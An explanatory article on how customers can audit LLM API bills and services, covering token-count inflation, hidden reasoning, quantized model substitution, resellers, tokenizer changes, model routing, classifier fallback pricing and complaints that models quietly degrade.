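A model can split the same word into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The text is identical, so the customer has no reason to suspect anything. A seller could also advertise half the usual price per token, report twice as many tokens, and look like the cheapest on the market.

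One defence is to make the seller publish the probability the model gave to each token. Many systems discard very unlikely tokens before choosing the next one, so these probabilities would reveal a strange division of a word that the model couldn't have written. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the division with the most tokens that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

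A company can overcharge without finding the longest plausible split, though. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens and reports the result only if it looks plausible. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, with the models set to write more randomly than usual. For a small Llama model, the program raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the system discarded only the least likely tokens, which made up 1% of the probability. The overcharge fell to 1.8% when the system discarded 5%, and to 0.28% at 10%.

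Their remedy is to charge by the character, since "Damascus" has eight characters however the seller divides it into tokens. They proved that, among prices that are sums over tokens, only those that depend on the characters alone remove the incentive to misreport. To convert its prices, a seller can multiply the price per token by the average number of tokens per character. For example, at a quarter of a token per character, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters.

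Charging by character keeps the seller's average margin the same but makes some answers unprofitable. With the Llama model and an average margin of 20%, the seller made money on 92.4% of answers. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers in languages other than English. Charging by character wouldn't stop a seller from making its model wordier, and it wouldn't help with hidden reasoning, since customers can't count characters they can't see.

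All of these experiments used open-weight models, and the paper doesn't accuse any company of misreporting. It argues that sellers have a real incentive to misreport, especially small ones with little reputation to lose, and notes that carmakers falsified emissions data despite heavy regulation. A large company would risk much more. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so padding its bills would also falsify its revenue figures.

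### Hidden reasoning

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes reporting tokens that the model never wrote from padding the reasoning with text that adds nothing. Padding is harder to prove because the tokens exist, and a model may reason at great length without deliberate padding if its training rewarded long reasoning.

Customers have few ways to check their bills themselves. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can't turn off the model's reasoning, and the API returns it without the text unless they ask for it. Anthropic may also refuse requests that push the model to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer. These refusals make distillation harder, but they also remove one way to check a bill.

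*CoIn* (2025) proposes an independent auditor. The seller turns its hidden tokens into numerical fingerprints and links them in a hash tree, which lets the auditor check the number of tokens. The auditor also tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer, so that the seller can't inflate the count with filler. In experiments, the method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

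*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates, from the customer's side, how much reasoning a question and its answer should have needed. This could expose a bill several times too high, but is much less likely to prove a 20% overcharge, because the length of honestly reported reasoning varies so much between tasks.

The auditor in *CoIn* depends on material the seller supplies, and *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest seller can pass audits that rest on its own evidence. So the 94.7% measures how well the method catches the kinds of cheating in the experiments, but not how well it would catch a seller determined to evade it.

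A customer might also pay for high reasoning effort and get less. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a test for this that doesn't need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so it suits proprietary models better.

### Which model answers

The cheapest way to swap a model is often to quantize it, which means storing its parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory and runs faster. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested ways for customers to detect this and other substitutions.

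| Test | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 98% accurate between different models and 80% between sizes of one family, in earlier work | About 50% for quantized models, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Models often give their family and developer | Under 5% success on size or quantization; hidden instructions can change the answer |
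| Compare the statistics of many answers | Has some power to detect a larger model that is always quantized | No better than chance when 20% of answers come from the quantized model |
| Run standard benchmarks | A much weaker model scores lower | Quantized models score almost the same |
| Compare the probabilities of each token | Sensitive even to small changes in a model | Needs a reference copy, and many sellers don't reveal the probabilities |

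On a test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. On GPQA Diamond, the quantized version scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%. A customer who is given the quantized version and can't tell the difference on any task may not have lost much. Smaller models' scores fell more. Quantization lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

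The 20% result matters most for a seller that wants to avoid detection. If the substitute costs half as much to run, using it for a fifth of answers cuts serving costs by 10%. A seller could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Secure hardware offers stronger proof. Some recent Nvidia chips can isolate a model while it runs and certify which software and parameters they loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues, using these features reduced total output by 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs. The customer still has to trust the chipmaker, and the seller has to agree to use the system.

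#### Evidence about real sellers

These experiments show only what a seller could do. Some of the best evidence about real services comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), who developed the statistical test that Cai and colleagues used. They compared answers from 31 commercial services running Llama models with answers generated using the parameters Meta had published, and found that 11 of the services gave measurably different answers.

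A host's answers can differ from the original model's without any cheating, because hosts use different chips and software, and a small rounding difference can change an early word and everything after it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies of two open-weight models, with random choice switched off, and the answers never matched exactly. Some of the 11 services may have quantized the model without saying so, and others may have run it in good faith on different software.

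Much of the work in 2026 is about relays, businesses that resell access to other companies' models. Auditors can compare a relay's answers with those from the developer's own API, so they can test claims about Claude or GPT as well as open-weight models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a fingerprint for each of 16 models from ten families. It tests whether a service matches the fingerprint of the model it claims to sell and, if the service mixes models, estimates the share of answers that come from a substitute. In the main tests the researchers knew which model was answering, so the results measure how accurate the method is, not how common substitution is among relays.

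Another audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, reports deceptive claims by unofficial resellers, known as "shadow APIs". Cheating by resellers is a reason to buy directly from developers and isn't evidence against them. A company selling its own proprietary model is harder to audit because nobody outside the company has a reference copy.

### A new tokenizer at the same price

Companies can also openly increase the number of tokens that the same text uses. Anthropic changed its tokenizer in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, which kept the $5 and $25 prices of Opus 4.6. It said the same input could produce up to 35% more tokens, depending on the content. For Sonnet 5 in June, Anthropic put the increase at about 30%, confirming the figure customers had been repeating.

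The table applies a 30% increase to a text that used to be one million input tokens. The percentage changes are the same for output tokens.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens in the text | Cost of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $5 | 1.0 million | $5.00 |
| Opus 4.7 | $5 | 1.3 million | $6.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | 1.3 million | $5.20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | 1.0 million | $3.00 |
| Sonnet 5, launch offer | $2 | 1.3 million | $2.60 |
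| Sonnet 5, planned price | $3 | 1.3 million | $3.90 |

If Opus 5.5 uses the same tokenizer as the models before it, September's 20% price cut didn't quite bring the cost of a given text back to the level of Opus 4.6. When Sonnet 5 launched, Willison noted that its lower price was an offer due to end on August 31. If it had ended then, customers would have paid 30% more for the same text than with Sonnet 4.6, even though the list price was the same. But in October Anthropic was still charging the lower price, $2 and $10, for the next version, Sonnet 5.5.

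OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* measured the change using its customers' requests. Prompts of more than 10,000 tokens grew by 32% to 34%, and smaller ones by 42% to 45%. The growth in smaller prompts exceeds Anthropic's range, but OpenRouter compared different requests before and after the change, so part of the excess may come from differences in what people asked.

Unlike overstating the token count, splitting the text into more tokens also raises the seller's costs, because the model has to process and write the extra tokens. Anthropic says the new tokenizer improves performance. Under per-character pricing, Anthropic would have borne the extra cost, so it would have had a reason to adopt the tokenizer only if the improvement was worth it.

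The total bill also depends on how much the model writes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 on an internal coding test, but warned that it reasons more at high effort and advised customers to measure their own use. Sonnet 5's price is 33% lower than Sonnet 4.6's, so a task can use up to 50% more tokens before it costs more, but the tokenizer alone accounts for most of that increase. If Sonnet 5 reads or writes over 15% more text than Sonnet 4.6, it no longer saves money. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) tested whether "newer and cheaper means better" by running 150 agent tasks on the two Sonnet models, and found the answer more complicated.

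#### Comparing companies

Different tokenizers also make list prices hard to compare between companies. Playcode, a maker of coding software, found that Anthropic's newest tokenizer produced 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens as GPT's from the same files. In September, it also compared its token counts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 with real bills, and they matched exactly. Such checks on named companies are rare, but this one doesn't show whether hidden reasoning is billed accurately.

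These ratios could reverse the earlier comparison of a million-token agent session, which costs about $0.75 on Fable 5.2 and $0.95 on GPT-6.2 Astra at list prices. Astra is cheaper if the same work takes over 26% more tokens on Fable, and every ratio Playcode measured is above that. At 1.5 times as many tokens, the session would cost $1.13 on Fable. Playcode measured files of code with slightly older models, so the ratio for a whole session might differ.

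### Automatic routing

A router chooses a model for each request, which can save a lot of money. If a small model costs 0.2 cents per answer and a large one costs 2 cents, sending 70% of questions to the small one cuts the average cost from 2 cents to 0.74 cents. It is difficult to recognise which questions are easy before answering them.

OpenAI made routing the default in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the difficulty of the question and on instructions such as "think hard about this". After users reached their usage limits, a smaller version took over. On a flat-fee plan, the router affected OpenAI's costs and the quality of the answers, but not what the subscriber paid. Developers using the API still chose a model by name.

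A few days after the launch, Altman reported that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. At least at first, then, the router gave many people more expensive answers than they had been choosing, although many users assumed its purpose was to save money. OpenAI soon let paying users pick between fast and reasoning modes again. In December 2025 it removed the router for free and Go users, who then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

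Google still routes free users automatically, as with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so users of both companies' apps now have to pay to control which model answers.

### Who pays when Fable falls back to Opus

Anthropic switches from Fable to Opus to guard against misuse, not to save money. In its apps, a label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

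The API's record also identifies the model that answered, but a developer has to look for it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that if the block comes before any text appears, a streamed answer starts with Opus and contains no marker of the switch. They recommend checking the usage record for every answer.

Customers pay Opus rates for what Opus writes, but they may also pay for the blocked request. At launch in June, Anthropic didn't charge for input if it blocked a request before Fable had written anything. By September it charged for such requests when the block concerned biology, distillation or frontier model development, but still didn't charge when it concerned cybersecurity. It said the charges were meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms were rarest in the categories it charged for.

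The table shows the cost of a request with 20,000 tokens of new input and a 2,000-token answer, at the prices of Fable 5.1 and the Opus models that replaced it. It assumes Anthropic charges the blocked input at Fable's normal rate.

| What happens | Fable charge | Opus charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | $0.30 | – | $0.30 |
| Anthropic blocks it for cybersecurity, and Opus 4.8 answers | – | $0.15 | $0.15 |
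| Anthropic blocks it for biology, and Opus 5 answers | $0.20 | $0.15 | $0.35 |

A biologist whose harmless question sets off the classifier therefore pays 17% more for an answer from a weaker model. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays Fable's rates for the input and the text already written, and Opus rates for the rest.

Opus 4.8 can't use Fable's cache, so a conversation Fable has stored must be stored again. This normally costs about 63 cents for a 100,000-token conversation, but Anthropic gives a credit that reduces the cost to 5 cents, the price of reading the conversation from a cache.

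The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can be switched to another model even when their own message was harmless. mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* warns that a programmer's configuration file can trigger a switch on the first message. *Auditing a Model You Can See But Can't Price*, from futurestackreviews, points out that a test that seems to run on Fable may mix two models unless the tester records which one answered each time. Fallback is no longer limited to the top tier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switches for a narrow set of requests to Opus 5 and 5.5.

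### Claims that companies quietly weaken models

Users often complain that a model was excellent at launch and got worse a few weeks later. They usually suspect that the company is saving money by quantizing the model or making it reason less. Less reasoning saves the company money on subscribers, but it lowers revenue from API customers, who pay for every reasoning token. A company that wanted to cheat API customers would do better to run a cheaper model and let it write as much as before.

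Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that the later one scored much worse on a test of recognising prime numbers, which seemed to confirm the complaints. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the test contained only primes, and that neither version was working out the answer. The earlier one nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the later one that it wasn't. The model's behaviour had changed, which can break a customer's software, but the test didn't show that it had become less capable.

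Complaints that Claude's answers had got worse in August and September 2025 turned out to be right. Anthropic traced the decline, which its tests had missed, to three bugs. One sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of work, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The company said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that, but bugs are a plausible explanation. One of them corrupted answers in ways that would save no money, such as inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English text.

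GPT-5's launch had a similar problem. Altman said the router had broken for part of a day and made the model seem "way dumber". In both cases, users noticed a real decline, and only the company explained it in detail.

Changes to default settings can look like hidden cuts even if the company announces them. Opus 5 ran at high effort by default, whereas Opus 5.5 runs at medium. Anthropic's documentation lists this change and adds that the new model tends to reason more at any given setting. A developer who upgrades without reading the documentation might get worse answers on hard tasks, or smaller bills, and not know why.

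Individual users can rarely tell from experience whether a model has changed. If its success rate fell from 80% to 75%, a tester would need about 1,100 tasks before the change and another 1,100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 80 tasks before and 80 after. People also tend to give a model harder work as they come to trust it, so it may fail more often even if it has not changed.

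A useful test would run the same private tasks every day from launch, keep the effort setting fixed, and record which model answered. It should cover both the API and the subscription app, because the company has a much stronger incentive to cut reasoning in the app. A lower score would show only that the service got worse, and finding out why would require the company's internal records.
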